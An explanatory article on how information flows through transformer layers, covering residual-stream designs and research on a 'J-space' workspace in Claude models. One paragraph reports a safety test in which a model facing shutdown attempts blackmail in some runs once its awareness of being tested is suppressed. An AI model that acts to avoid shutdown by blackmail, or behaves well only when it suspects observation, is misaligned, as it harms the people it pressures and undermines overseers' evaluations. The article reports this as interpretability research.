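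One dimension is enough for two names. For longer lists, the team wrote prompts that mention several objects and then repeat all but one, leaving the model to supply the missing object. They set the outputs of three inhibition components to points on a three-dimensional grid and recorded which object the mover head attended to. The space was divided by list position, with regions for the first and last objects and a wedge for each object in between. A point in the space works somewhat like an address. The wedges got thinner as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

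This explains why GPT-2 gets worse at the task as lists get longer, even though attention can reach any position. The researchers then moved the three components to the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and with eight it reached about 51 percent, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. They had to know the answer to choose the region, so the gain shows that the mover head can follow a good signal, but not that GPT-2 could have produced one.

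An engineer might call these channels private lines in a shared cable. A full bus also needs a format that many components use. The leading candidate for that format is the J-space, the part of Claude's activations that Anthropic describes as a workspace.

Wang looked for shared directions in smaller models by adding up all the heads' scores. The method takes the ten directions with the highest totals and keeps the two that carry the most information about a token's position relative to information about its identity. In Pythia-6.9B, these are two dimensions out of 4,096. Deleting the two directions eliminated 82 to 96 percent of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions had almost no effect.

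But the same deletion also raised that model's prediction penalty on ordinary text by 8.6. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give a total penalty of about 10.8, so the model had lost nearly all of its ability to predict text, not just its ability to copy. The GPT-2 large result is better evidence of a channel that matters especially for copying, because the deletion there removed 82 percent of copying and added only 1.3 to the penalty.

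### Hewitt's objection

Elhage and colleagues call the stream "deeply linear", a description researchers often cite to justify tools that add a direction to the stream or read one from it. John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in. The vector at a late layer is the sum of all the earlier outputs. But if a researcher adds a vector v at layer 10, the vector at layer 20 does not simply change by v, because every layer in between responds nonlinearly to its changed input.

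Suppose the stream holds 1 along some direction. If the value there exceeds 2, a later neuron adds the excess along the same direction. Without intervention, the final value is 1. If a researcher adds 0.5 before the neuron, the final value rises by 0.5. If the researcher instead adds 3, the neuron's input is 4 and it adds 2, so the final value rises by 5, to 6.

Hewitt also argues that the sum is trivial. In a network without residual connections, each layer's input is also a weighted sum of the earlier outputs, with a weight of one on the latest output and zero on the others, so the sum doesn't make a transformer any more linear than other networks.

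Hewitt is right about the tools. The update rule doesn't guarantee that adding a direction will have a proportional or even predictable effect twenty layers later, so people who use such methods have to show by experiment that they work. He accepts that they often do, up to a point, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions in which additive changes carry through to later layers.

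The bus reading still holds without end-to-end linearity, because it requires only that a later component can receive an earlier component's output without going through the ones in between. Hewitt's comparison illustrates this, since a network with zeros on all but the latest output is a pipeline, while one with ones on all outputs has a shared channel. Virtual weights describe only the direct route between two components, not the indirect routes through other layers or what the receiving component does with its input. The strongest support for them is therefore experimental. For example, Merullo and colleagues found a direction in the weights and then used it to control which name the mover head avoided.

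### Redesigning the channel

Until recently almost every large language model used the same update rule, which made it hard to say whether a single summed stream was necessary or just customary. Developers have now trained large models with other arrangements.

Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel ones. Each layer takes a weighted combination of the streams as its input and adds its output back to them in learned proportions, and a small matrix mixes the streams. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports that this improves performance but makes training severely unstable. *mHC-SSM* (2026), which applies DeepSeek's method to a different kind of language model, explains that multiplying many unrestricted mixing matrices can amplify or shrink signals without limit. For example, a factor of 1.1 per layer grows to almost 14,000 over 100 layers.

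DeepSeek addresses this by allowing only mixing matrices with no negative entries, in which every row and column sums to one. If two streams hold 4 and 0 and each passes a tenth of its content to the other, they end up with 3.6 and 0.4, and the total is still 4. The sum of all the streams therefore follows the ordinary update rule, except that a learned factor scales each layer's output. The constrained design thus still contains a shared additive channel, with extra ones alongside it. DeepSeek uses this design in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

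*Attention Residuals* (2026), from the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, goes further and makes each layer's input a weighted average of all earlier outputs instead of a fixed sum. The team objects that an ordinary layer sees only the total, from which it cannot recover an individual earlier output. The total also grows with depth, so later layers have to write ever larger outputs to have any influence. In the new design, each layer has a learned vector, which the model compares with every earlier output to set the weights, much as an attention head does with token positions. A version that uses fewer resources first adds up the outputs within blocks of layers, then takes a weighted average of the block totals.

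The cheaper version reached the same prediction penalty as an ordinary model trained with 1.25 times as much computing. In a 48-billion-parameter model it matched or beat the ordinary design on all 15 benchmarks. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another large model that uses it. The team also compared several designs at a smaller size:

| Design | Prediction penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1.766 |
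| DenseFormer: all earlier outputs, with fixed learned weights | 1.767 |
| The eight latest outputs and the token's own vector | 1.764 |
| DeepSeek's constrained hyper-connections | 1.747 |
| Attention over blocks of four layers | 1.746 |
| Attention over all earlier outputs | 1.737 |

The Kimi Team takes the DenseFormer result as a sign that the weights have to depend on the input. But in another of the team's tests, its design still reached 1.749 with learned weights that did not depend on the input. This gave more than half of the full improvement, so the need for input-dependent weights is less clear.

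A single summed stream is therefore not necessary, but the best alternative lowers the penalty by less than 2 percent. The alternatives also still work as a bus, because a later layer can read what much earlier layers wrote. Training didn't produce a radically different arrangement either. In *Attention Residuals*, most layers put the largest weight on the output just before them, with some weight on the token's own vector and occasionally on much earlier layers.

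These weights are visible every time the model runs, so one might hope simply to read off which layers communicate. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable*, tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with the block design, using an artificial task of looking up values in a list. The test removed one kind of source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell:

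| Source | Average weight (attention / MLP) | Fall when removed (attention / MLP) |
|---|---|---|
| The token's own vector | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.13 / 6.38 |
| Older blocks | 0.37 / 0.08 | 1.89 / −0.19 |
| The latest finished block | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| The current block | 0.34 / 0.60 | 2.44 / 1.25 |

Javadov also ran an ordinary model through the same software, which assigned it weights by a fixed formula. The resulting table put 84 percent of the weight on the current block, but this reflected only the formula. Even in the model that had learned its weights, the largest weight did not mark the most important source. Someone judging by the weights alone would have wrongly named older blocks as the main input to attention and the current block as the main input to the MLP layers.

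## A shared workspace inside language models: how it was found and what it does

The evidence for the J-space as a shared format comes mainly from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues. They compare the J-space to the workspace in a theory of consciousness. That theory borrowed from the blackboard software of the 1970s, so the J-space's resemblances to the theory and to the software are not independent.

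### From Hearsay-II to consciousness

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In passages from his 1988 book, quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), he gives "global workspace", "blackboard" and "bulletin board" as three names for a central information exchange through which specialised processors communicate. For these names he cites work by Raj Reddy, Lee Erman and Victor Lesser, who helped build Hearsay-II. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars, 1997) credits the architecture to modelling groups led by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. *Evolutionary Advantages of Stimulus-Driven EEG Phase Transitions in the Upper Cortical Layers* (Kozma, Baars and Geld, 2021) also traces it to models in which knowledge sources post messages to a shared store.

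Baars connected this architecture with evidence from psychology by comparing pairs of similar processes, one conscious and one not. For example, someone who reads the word "focus" in a sentence is aware of the word but not of classifying it as a noun, although the sentence would make no sense without that classification. In his theory, specialists compete for access to the workspace and no central executive assigns the work, whereas Hearsay-II had a scheduler that chose every action. He also linked the workspace to the narrow limits of consciousness, such as the seven or so unrelated items that people can keep in immediate memory, while Hearsay-II's blackboard held dozens of rival hypotheses.

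A network that resembles Baars's workspace will therefore also resemble a blackboard in every feature he took from the software. These shared features shouldn't count twice as evidence that training rediscovers engineers' designs. Only the features on which the two differ, such as the scheduler and the capacity, can show which description fits a network better.

### Finding the words a model is ready to say

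People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues first looked for representations that dispose a model to say something. They then tested these for four other properties of a workspace: the model can activate them when instructed, use them as steps in reasoning, apply many operations to the same one, and do routine work without them. The search selected only for the first property, so the representations could have failed these tests.

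The search method is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case, each entry gives the change in one number of the final stream vector per unit of a tiny change in one number of an earlier stream vector. Write x(n, t) for the stream vector at layer n and token position t. The lens for layer n is then a single matrix,

Jₙ = average of ∂x(final, t′) / ∂x(n, t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.

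Averaging across texts separates what a direction generally makes the model say from how the model uses it in one particular text. Suppose a direction is active whenever spiders come up. In a question about legs, a small push along it might raise the score of "8" by 0.9 per unit and the score of "spider" by only 0.4. In two other texts, it might raise the score of "spider" by 0.5 and 0.6 and leave the score of "8" unchanged. The first text alone would link the direction to "8", but averaging all three would link it to "spider", whose score rises by 0.5 per unit on average, compared with 0.3 for "8".

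To read an activation x, the researchers multiply it by Jₙ, rescale the result, and apply the model's usual output matrix W:

readout = softmax(W · norm(Jₙ x))

The softmax turns the token scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The top-ranked tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later. Each row of the product W Jₙ is a direction that corresponds to one token, which the researchers call a J-lens vector.

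An older method, the logit lens, leaves out Jₙ and so assumes that every layer uses the same format as the final layer. Another, the tuned lens, fits a map for each layer that predicts the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on a question that the model answers "red" after working out that the planet in question is Mars. Through the middle and later layers, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave unreadable fragments until 58 percent of the way through the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent onwards and missed the step through Mars. Flexible alignment maps can do some of the network's computing themselves, and the tuned lens's failure is a mild case of this problem. The researchers calculate the Jacobian lens directly from the network and never fit it to the right answers or intermediate steps,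 so it is much less prone to this problem.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so every activation exactly equals some combination of J-lens vectors. Saying that an activation is "made of" these vectors would therefore be uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues instead define the J-space as the set of all combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative weights. If only one vector is allowed and the choices are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the J-space consists of two rays. Its closest point to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is the activation's J-space component, and (0, 1) is the remainder. With thousands of vectors, an algorithm searches for a good combination step by step. The researchers admit that the limit on the number of vectors is somewhat arbitrary, so the boundary of the J-space is partly their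 choice.

They also use the vectors to change an activation. To exchange two concepts, they put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate coordinates c, the amounts of the two vectors that best account for the activation. Then they exchange the two amounts:

new x = x + V(swapped c − c)

Let the vector for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (2.3, 0.4, 4) is the sum of 2 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant", and a remainder of (0, 0, 4). The swap changes the amounts to 0.5 units of "spider" and 2 of "ant" and leaves the remainder the same, so the activation becomes (1.7, 1.6, 4).

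The researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens readout at the middle layers. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They then ran the same test on 50 questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, each time choosing a random substitute of the same kind. The answer that fits the substitute ranked first in 54 percent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Random damage to the network would rarely produce that answer, so the successes are good evidence that later layers use the intermediate concept.

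Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier, by the median, than swapping the answer. The two swaps should work at the same depth if the "spider" vector simply contained some of the "8" vector. The result is even clearer for the sum "(4+17)*2+7=", where Sonnet 4.5 goes through 21 and 42 on the way to 49. Swapping 42 for 63 made 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Swapping 21 for 63 made it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different steps remained, and a vector that only pushed towards one answer could not do this.

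These results show that J-lens vectors can redirect reasoning, but other directions that carry the same concept might do it equally well. To check, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over several prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of such a direction typically accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of its variance. Over 90 questions, swapping along each part had these effects:

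| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the separately found direction | 61% |
| The rest of that direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row explains much of the 28 percent. When the researchers change the larger part of the representation, later layers can work out the new concept from it and write that concept into the J-space. When this route is blocked, the change almost never reaches the answer. This is strong evidence, which ablation alone could not have provided, that two-step reasoning passes through the J-space.

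Silent steps like this can also affect behaviour that auditors care about. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71 percent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3 percent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still declined in most runs, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

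### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

Verbal report is the least surprising property to confirm because it is the closest to the lens's definition. The researchers asked the model to think of something from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and then name it. If the model was about to answer "Soccer", replacing the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector made it answer "Rugby".

As in the reasoning test, the researchers checked whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. They recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Swapping along that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent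 for the remainder and 88 percent for the J-lens vectors. When the researchers stopped the remainder from re-creating the concept in the J-space, its success rate fell from 5 percent to zero.

The researchers rescaled all these changes to the same size. Variance grows with the square of length, so a part with 6.5 percent of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. The rescaling therefore strengthened the J-space part nearly four times as much as the remainder. As a result, the test tells us more about which directions a report responds to than about how much each part contributes at its normal size. A second experiment partly addresses this limitation. The researchers injected a concept while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it detected an implanted thought. The remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

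The evidence that a model can call up concepts on instruction is more mixed. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the top word in the readout partway through "crookedly". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither number was in the copied sentence. But on tasks like these, just mentioning the fruit or the sum in the prompt had almost as much effect as the instruction to concentrate. The model does have some control, because telling it that the concept was irrelevant lowered the concept's presence well below that level. Telling it not to think about the concept barely lowered it.

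Gurnee and colleagues ran a better test of control, checking whether an instruction can change the J-space without changing the model's representation of what it is reading. They showed the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-space readout. They also used a probe for real Python code, from which they had removed everything in the J-space. Its reading hardly changed with the instruction, but did change when the model read real Python. Similar tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters gave the same pattern. The J-space can therefore represent what the model was told to imagine while other parts of the activation continue to represent the actual text.

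### One concept, sixteen functions

If the J-space is a shared format, many components should be able to use the same message. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about different facts related to one concept, such as France's capital, main language, and continent. They swapped "France" for "China" in the same way in every prompt. Each answer changed to the correct one for China, although the swap didn't specify which fact was needed.

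The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category. Each function had 12 possible swaps among four concepts, which made 192 trials. The new concept's answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. But doubling overshoots. In the spider example, it would leave −1 unit of "spider" and 3.5 of "ant", a combination the model might never produce itself, so 76 is the better guide to ordinary processing.

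Swaps succeeded 40 percent of the time overall, but the rate varied widely by category. They worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, none for number words, and 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, with months doing better. Swaps mostly failed when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens vector. This is expected from the formula, because if an activation contains 0.1 units of "four" and none of "nine", exchanging the two moves only 0.1 units. A failed swap can therefore mean either that the model does not use the J-space for that concept, or that it does but the lens has the wrong direction.

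Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open for number words. Their arithmetic example suggests that the model doesn't handle all numbers the same way. Swaps worked for 21 and 42, which the model had to compute. Swapping 4 or 17, which were in the prompt, had essentially no effect, and swapping the final 7 had a partial effect. Numbers in the prompt may often reach the arithmetic by another route, while results needed for a later step go through the J-space. This is a guess from very few cases, but it would be easy to test with more sums.

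Some failures certainly come from the lens, because it has one vector per token and many concepts have no single-token name. "Blackmail" appears in the readout only as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get around this, the researchers built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and extracted the direction that best distinguished them from the activations for other words.

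They used this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven while the model answered a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, and the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping just the first fragments of the two names did not have this effect. On a set of two-step questions, the original lens got much worse as the hidden word took up more tokens, while the template lens worked about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes skipped the hidden word and showed the answer, as the tuned lens does.

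Even with a larger vocabulary, the lens would still produce only a list of words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which word describes which. Software messages normally use named fields to record these relationships, and the J-space may have an equivalent that the lens cannot detect.

### What runs without the workspace

If every computation passed through the J-space, the J-space would be hard to distinguish from the residual stream as a whole. Baars's theory predicts that routine processing does not need the workspace. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, and tried several tasks that depend on the passage's language. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel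 García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held across eight passages, and answers to direct questions changed on nearly every trial. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks, so a word's presence there does not show that the model is using it.

The researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so when the model continued the text, it could still have read the language from J-space content at the passage's tokens. Another experiment partly addresses this gap. The model had to continue text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters fit on a line. No character counts appeared in the readout, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every position did not change where the model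 broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the answer changed from F to S. The swap could not do much while the model was continuing the text, since there was almost nothing to exchange. The more informative result is that the model kept track of line length without putting a count where the lens could detect it.

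A model can sometimes say a word without the J-space but need the J-space to avoid saying it. One prompt described croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France. The researchers removed the "France" vector in the early part of the layers where the J-space holds meaningful content. The model could still name France when asked to, but when asked for a country the sentence did not describe, it became much more likely to answer France by mistake. Across 63 such prompts, these mistakes became about five times as common.

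For a broader test, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already about to say. Even the heaviest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a text, or judging sentiment or grammar. Performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, open trivia questions, translation, sonnets, simple ciphers and two-step reasoning, where accuracy dropped almost to zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the written text held intermediate results that would otherwise have been held in the J-space.

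The researchers summarise the difference as one between flexible and automatic processing, which is roughly what the theory predicts. However, the tasks do not divide that neatly. Multiple-choice exams and open trivia both require factual knowledge, yet only performance on the trivia fell. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that do not need it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would hold whatever the experiments found. A real test would require sorting new tasks into the two groups before removing the vectors.

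## Whether the workspace is a blackboard or a broadcast hub

Once a concept is in Claude's J-space, many later processes can use it. The same would be true of a blackboard, a hub with subscriptions, or Baars's workspace, since all three let processes share results without calling one another. They differ in other ways:

| | Blackboard | Hub with subscriptions | Baars's workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
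| Capacity | Large: Hearsay-II held dozens of hypotheses | No set limit | Very small |
| Rival interpretations | Remain available, with ratings | Travel like any other message | Compete for entry |
| Receivers | Specialists whose conditions the contents satisfy | Processes that have registered | All specialists |
| Next step | A scheduler picks a specialist | Each receiver reacts on its own | Specialists react, with no central executive |

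*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes structural measurements, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that bear on most of these differences. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate assessments of the evidence, written at Anthropic's invitation. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped turn Baars's theory into a theory about neurons. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors study how theories of consciousness apply to AI. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also repeated some of the experiments on another model.

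### Where the workspace begins and ends

J-lens vectors exist at every layer but carry meaningful content at only some of them. To find out which, Gurnee and colleagues compared layers in pairs, checking whether the same vectors were close together in both. If "dog" is near "cat" and far from "tax" at two layers, those layers arrange the vectors similarly. The layers formed three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch, and a short final one.

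Other measurements changed at about the same depths. In the first third of the network, no tokens stood out in the lens readout. From about 38 percent of the way through, a few tokens stood out strongly, and the same token often ranked first at several neighbouring positions. After about 92 percent, the readout mostly showed the next token.

The J-space is therefore more like a message format than a separate bus. The middle layers share this format on a bus that runs the whole length of the network. The early layers run before the J-space has any content, and the last layers use the same directions to choose the next word instead.

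These measurements all use the lens, so the first third might contain workspace content that the lens can't detect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use the lens.

### Choosing one of two countries

The experiment used sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country. In place of the country's input vector, the researchers put a mixture of two. If a is the vector for France and b is the vector for China, the mixture is

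(1 − α)b + αa

They raised α from 0, which is pure China, to 1, which is pure France, and recorded the activation x at each layer. Then they measured how far x had moved along the straight line from the activation for pure China, x_b, to the one for pure France, x_a:

share = (x − x_b) · (x_a − x_b) / |x_a − x_b|²

Suppose x_b is (0, 0) and x_a is (4, 0). An activation of (1.6, 1) then has a share of 0.4, and one of (0.2, 1) has a share of 0.05.

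Over 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, the share in the early layers roughly followed α. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, it stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped from one to the other at a threshold. Even with the most ambiguous mixtures, the middle and late layers tended to favour one country, and which one depended on the sentence. This resembles what neuroscientists call ignition, in which a barely visible stimulus either sets off widespread, lasting brain activity or quickly fades.

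On a blackboard, both countries should remain as rival hypotheses, as REDDY and ANY did in Hearsay-II, so this result fits Baars's workspace better. But alternatives sometimes coexist in the J-space. When Claude silently counted the characters in a 40-character line, "forty" appeared in the readout along with 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". Those could be rival answers or a single imprecise estimate.

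The choice is sharper in some models than in others. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) lists the width of the switch for several models, measured from 10 to 90 percent of the way between the two countries. The width was 0.10 in Qwen3.6-27B, a transformer with 27 billion parameters, and 0.41 in Pythia-2.8B, a much smaller one. Wang and Reid also tested Mamba models, which have no attention heads and instead carry a running memory from token to token. The widths in the residual streams of three generations of Mamba were 0.30, 0.23 and 0.94.

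Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for ignition in 12 models by using a probe at each layer to predict some property of the text, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across layers and used its steepness as the index. The average was 130 for ordinary transformers and 69 for two Mamba models. Shuffling the labels lowered the average over 11 of the models from 113 to 12, so the index responds to real structure. Rahbar concludes that attention produces the sharp transitions.

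That conclusion is doubtful. Ignition is a sudden response to a gradual change in the stimulus, whereas the index measures how suddenly information becomes readable from one layer to the next. When Rahbar masked words to vary the input strength, the steepness did not rise with input strength as predicted, and several models scored highest when most of the words were missing. Three of the four predictions Rahbar made in advance failed in their original form.

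Probes that sample once per layer also can't distinguish the transition widths of the transformers and Mamba. Rahbar's formula divides 4.39 by the steepness to get the width in layers, which gives 0.03 for the transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. In the mixed-country test, which is closer to what neuroscientists mean by ignition, two of the three Mamba models switched more sharply than Pythia.

### How much fits

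Gurnee and colleagues estimated the J-space's capacity by rebuilding each activation from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the workspace layers, this typically took about 25 vectors. Together they explained less than 10 percent of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

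Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and counted how many of the listed words ranked in the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far ranked in the top 25 at each comma, even as the list grew longer. At any single layer, only one or two did.

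When all the words came from one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read only the first few items, including words it had not read yet. The model seems to have been representing the category through its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

Dehaene and Naccache at first thought 25 items were too many for a workspace, since people can hold only three or four in working memory. After seeing the list results, they accepted that the J-space holds only a small number of coherent ideas. That is much closer to Baars's workspace than to Hearsay-II, which had 90 words on its blackboard by the fifth step.

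Butlin and colleagues point out, however, that the lens finds only concepts with single-token names, so the real workspace may hold more than the lens detects. The estimates also apply to one token position at a time. A model that has read a thousand tokens has a thousand of these small stores, and its attention heads can read all of them. This design matches neither a single crowded blackboard nor a single narrow workspace.

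Some evidence suggests competition for space in the workspace. Claude could think about two concepts at once when told to, even at the same token, but it had more trouble solving a multi-step sum while holding an unrelated concept in mind. Dehaene and Naccache describe this interference as moderate and note that the limits of Claude's workspace may not resemble those of the human one.

### Amplifiers and broadcast heads

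A broadcast hub must send one message to many receivers. In a transformer, these are later layers and later token positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for special treatment of J-space content on the routes to both.

For the first route, they fed a unit vector into the next MLP layer and divided the length of the output by the typical output length for a random direction. For J-lens vectors, this gain was about 1 before the workspace layers, rose to about 10 within them, and fell again near the end of the network. For the directions that individual neurons write to, it stayed near 1 throughout. The measurement is approximate, because an MLP layer can respond differently when the vector arrives as part of a full activation.

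For the second route, the researchers scored every attention head on how strongly and how faithfully it passes on J-lens vectors. A head that amplified "France" but made it look more like "China" would score well on strength and badly on faithfulness. They ranked the heads in the workspace layers by the worse of their two scores and called the top 1 percent broadcast heads. As a control, they randomly rotated the whole set of J-lens vectors, which preserves the angles between them, and chose the best heads for the rotated set. Those heads scored much lower.

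Then they switched off the broadcast heads and compared the effects with those of switching off equally many random heads in the same layers:

| Measurement | Broadcast heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Top 25 words in the readout that stay there, at the most affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changes | 5% | 2% |
| Injected concepts that the model reports (54% with all heads on) | 9% | slightly above 54% |

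The last row is the strongest evidence for a hub. Losing a few heads barely affected ordinary prediction but nearly eliminated the model's ability to report a concept the researchers had planted earlier in the text.

Butlin and colleagues object that the lens may be biased towards influential directions. It selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so they would probably have large effects inside the model too, even if each worked through a separate mechanism. Comparing them with rotated vectors doesn't rule this out, because the rotated vectors weren't selected for influence. In a further test, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the J-space had the highest gain, but the researchers had used the lens to rank those features.

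Still, a direction can influence the output without any amplification by staying in the stream until the last layer, so the definition of the lens does not imply a gain of 10 in the middle of the network. A better control would use directions that affect the output just as much but don't correspond to words.

The J-space also resembles a hub in how it addresses messages. The swap of "France" for "China" did not specify its receivers. Not every process responded to every message, since Claude kept writing in Spanish after the swap of "Spanish" for "French". In a hub, this would mean the process that continues the text had not subscribed to that message. Baars's theory also allows for this, if the process received the message but did not act on it.

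### Specialists and a scheduler

The word "workspace" can cover several claims, and Butlin and colleagues separate three of them:

- **Privileged set.** Some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- **Privileged stream.** These representations also form a unit, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- **Full workspace.** The stream also connects specialised modules that work in parallel. It has limited capacity, sends its contents to every module, and selects new contents partly according to what is already there.

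They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. To show how the first could exist without the second, they imagine that some representations are accessible because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for creative writing, and that the two groups have little influence on each other. The lens would find both kinds, since both lead to words, but tracing the connections would reveal many separate links and no hub.

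The broadcast heads are the sort of shared mechanism that would show otherwise. But their scores are averages over many J-lens vectors, so each head may carry only a fragment of the J-space. Butlin and colleagues would find heads that accurately copied most of the J-space more convincing.

As for the full workspace, Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules. There is some evidence that entry to the J-space is selective. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When Claude was asked what came next, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The task therefore affects what enters the J-space, but nobody has yet worked out how.

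A more basic problem with the blackboard comparison is that a transformer runs all its layers in the same order whatever the J-space contains. Many neurons respond only when certain content is present, much as a Hearsay-II knowledge source had a condition part. But apart from the routers in mixture-of-experts models, a transformer has no counterpart to Hearsay-II's scheduler. By the criteria that blackboard practitioners agreed on in 1987, the J-space is a shared memory and not a blackboard system. It more closely resembles a hub with fixed subscriptions.

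Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found something in Qwen 3.6 27B that might act a little like a scheduler's request. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, such as one that means "what does it mean", and these tokens appeared in the lens readout when a sentence was ambiguous. For example, they appeared after a line about a drummer boy that ended in an unexpected line break, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. The Chinese tokens were much less common when extra text made the genre clear.

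The team then pushed the activations away from these directions and sampled 50 responses to each of six prompts. Qwen became less likely to detect a pun, a rhyme or a request for wordplay. It normally explained the joke that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, but in one altered run it listed the health benefits of eggs.

If the tokens trigger a process that resolves ambiguity, the contents of the store would be influencing what the network does next. But the tokens could equally be a by-product of confusion. Removing the directions had little effect, and pushing at any single position did nothing. Nanda calls the results preliminary and says it is hard to rule out that the push just damages the model.

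### The comparison with the brain

Dehaene and Naccache make the strongest case that the J-space is a real workspace. Nobody built a division between modules and a workspace into Claude, and training did not explicitly require one, yet a division between accessible and automatic processing appeared. They suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that brains and artificial systems both arrive at when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse intermediate results and report on their own processing.

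In their first draft, they objected that nobody had demonstrated ignition. To test for it, they proposed gradually varying the strength of a stimulus and checking whether the J-space switches suddenly while earlier layers respond smoothly. The mixed-country analysis, added to the paper later, came out largely as the theory predicts. This part of their case carries particular weight because the J-space could have failed the test.

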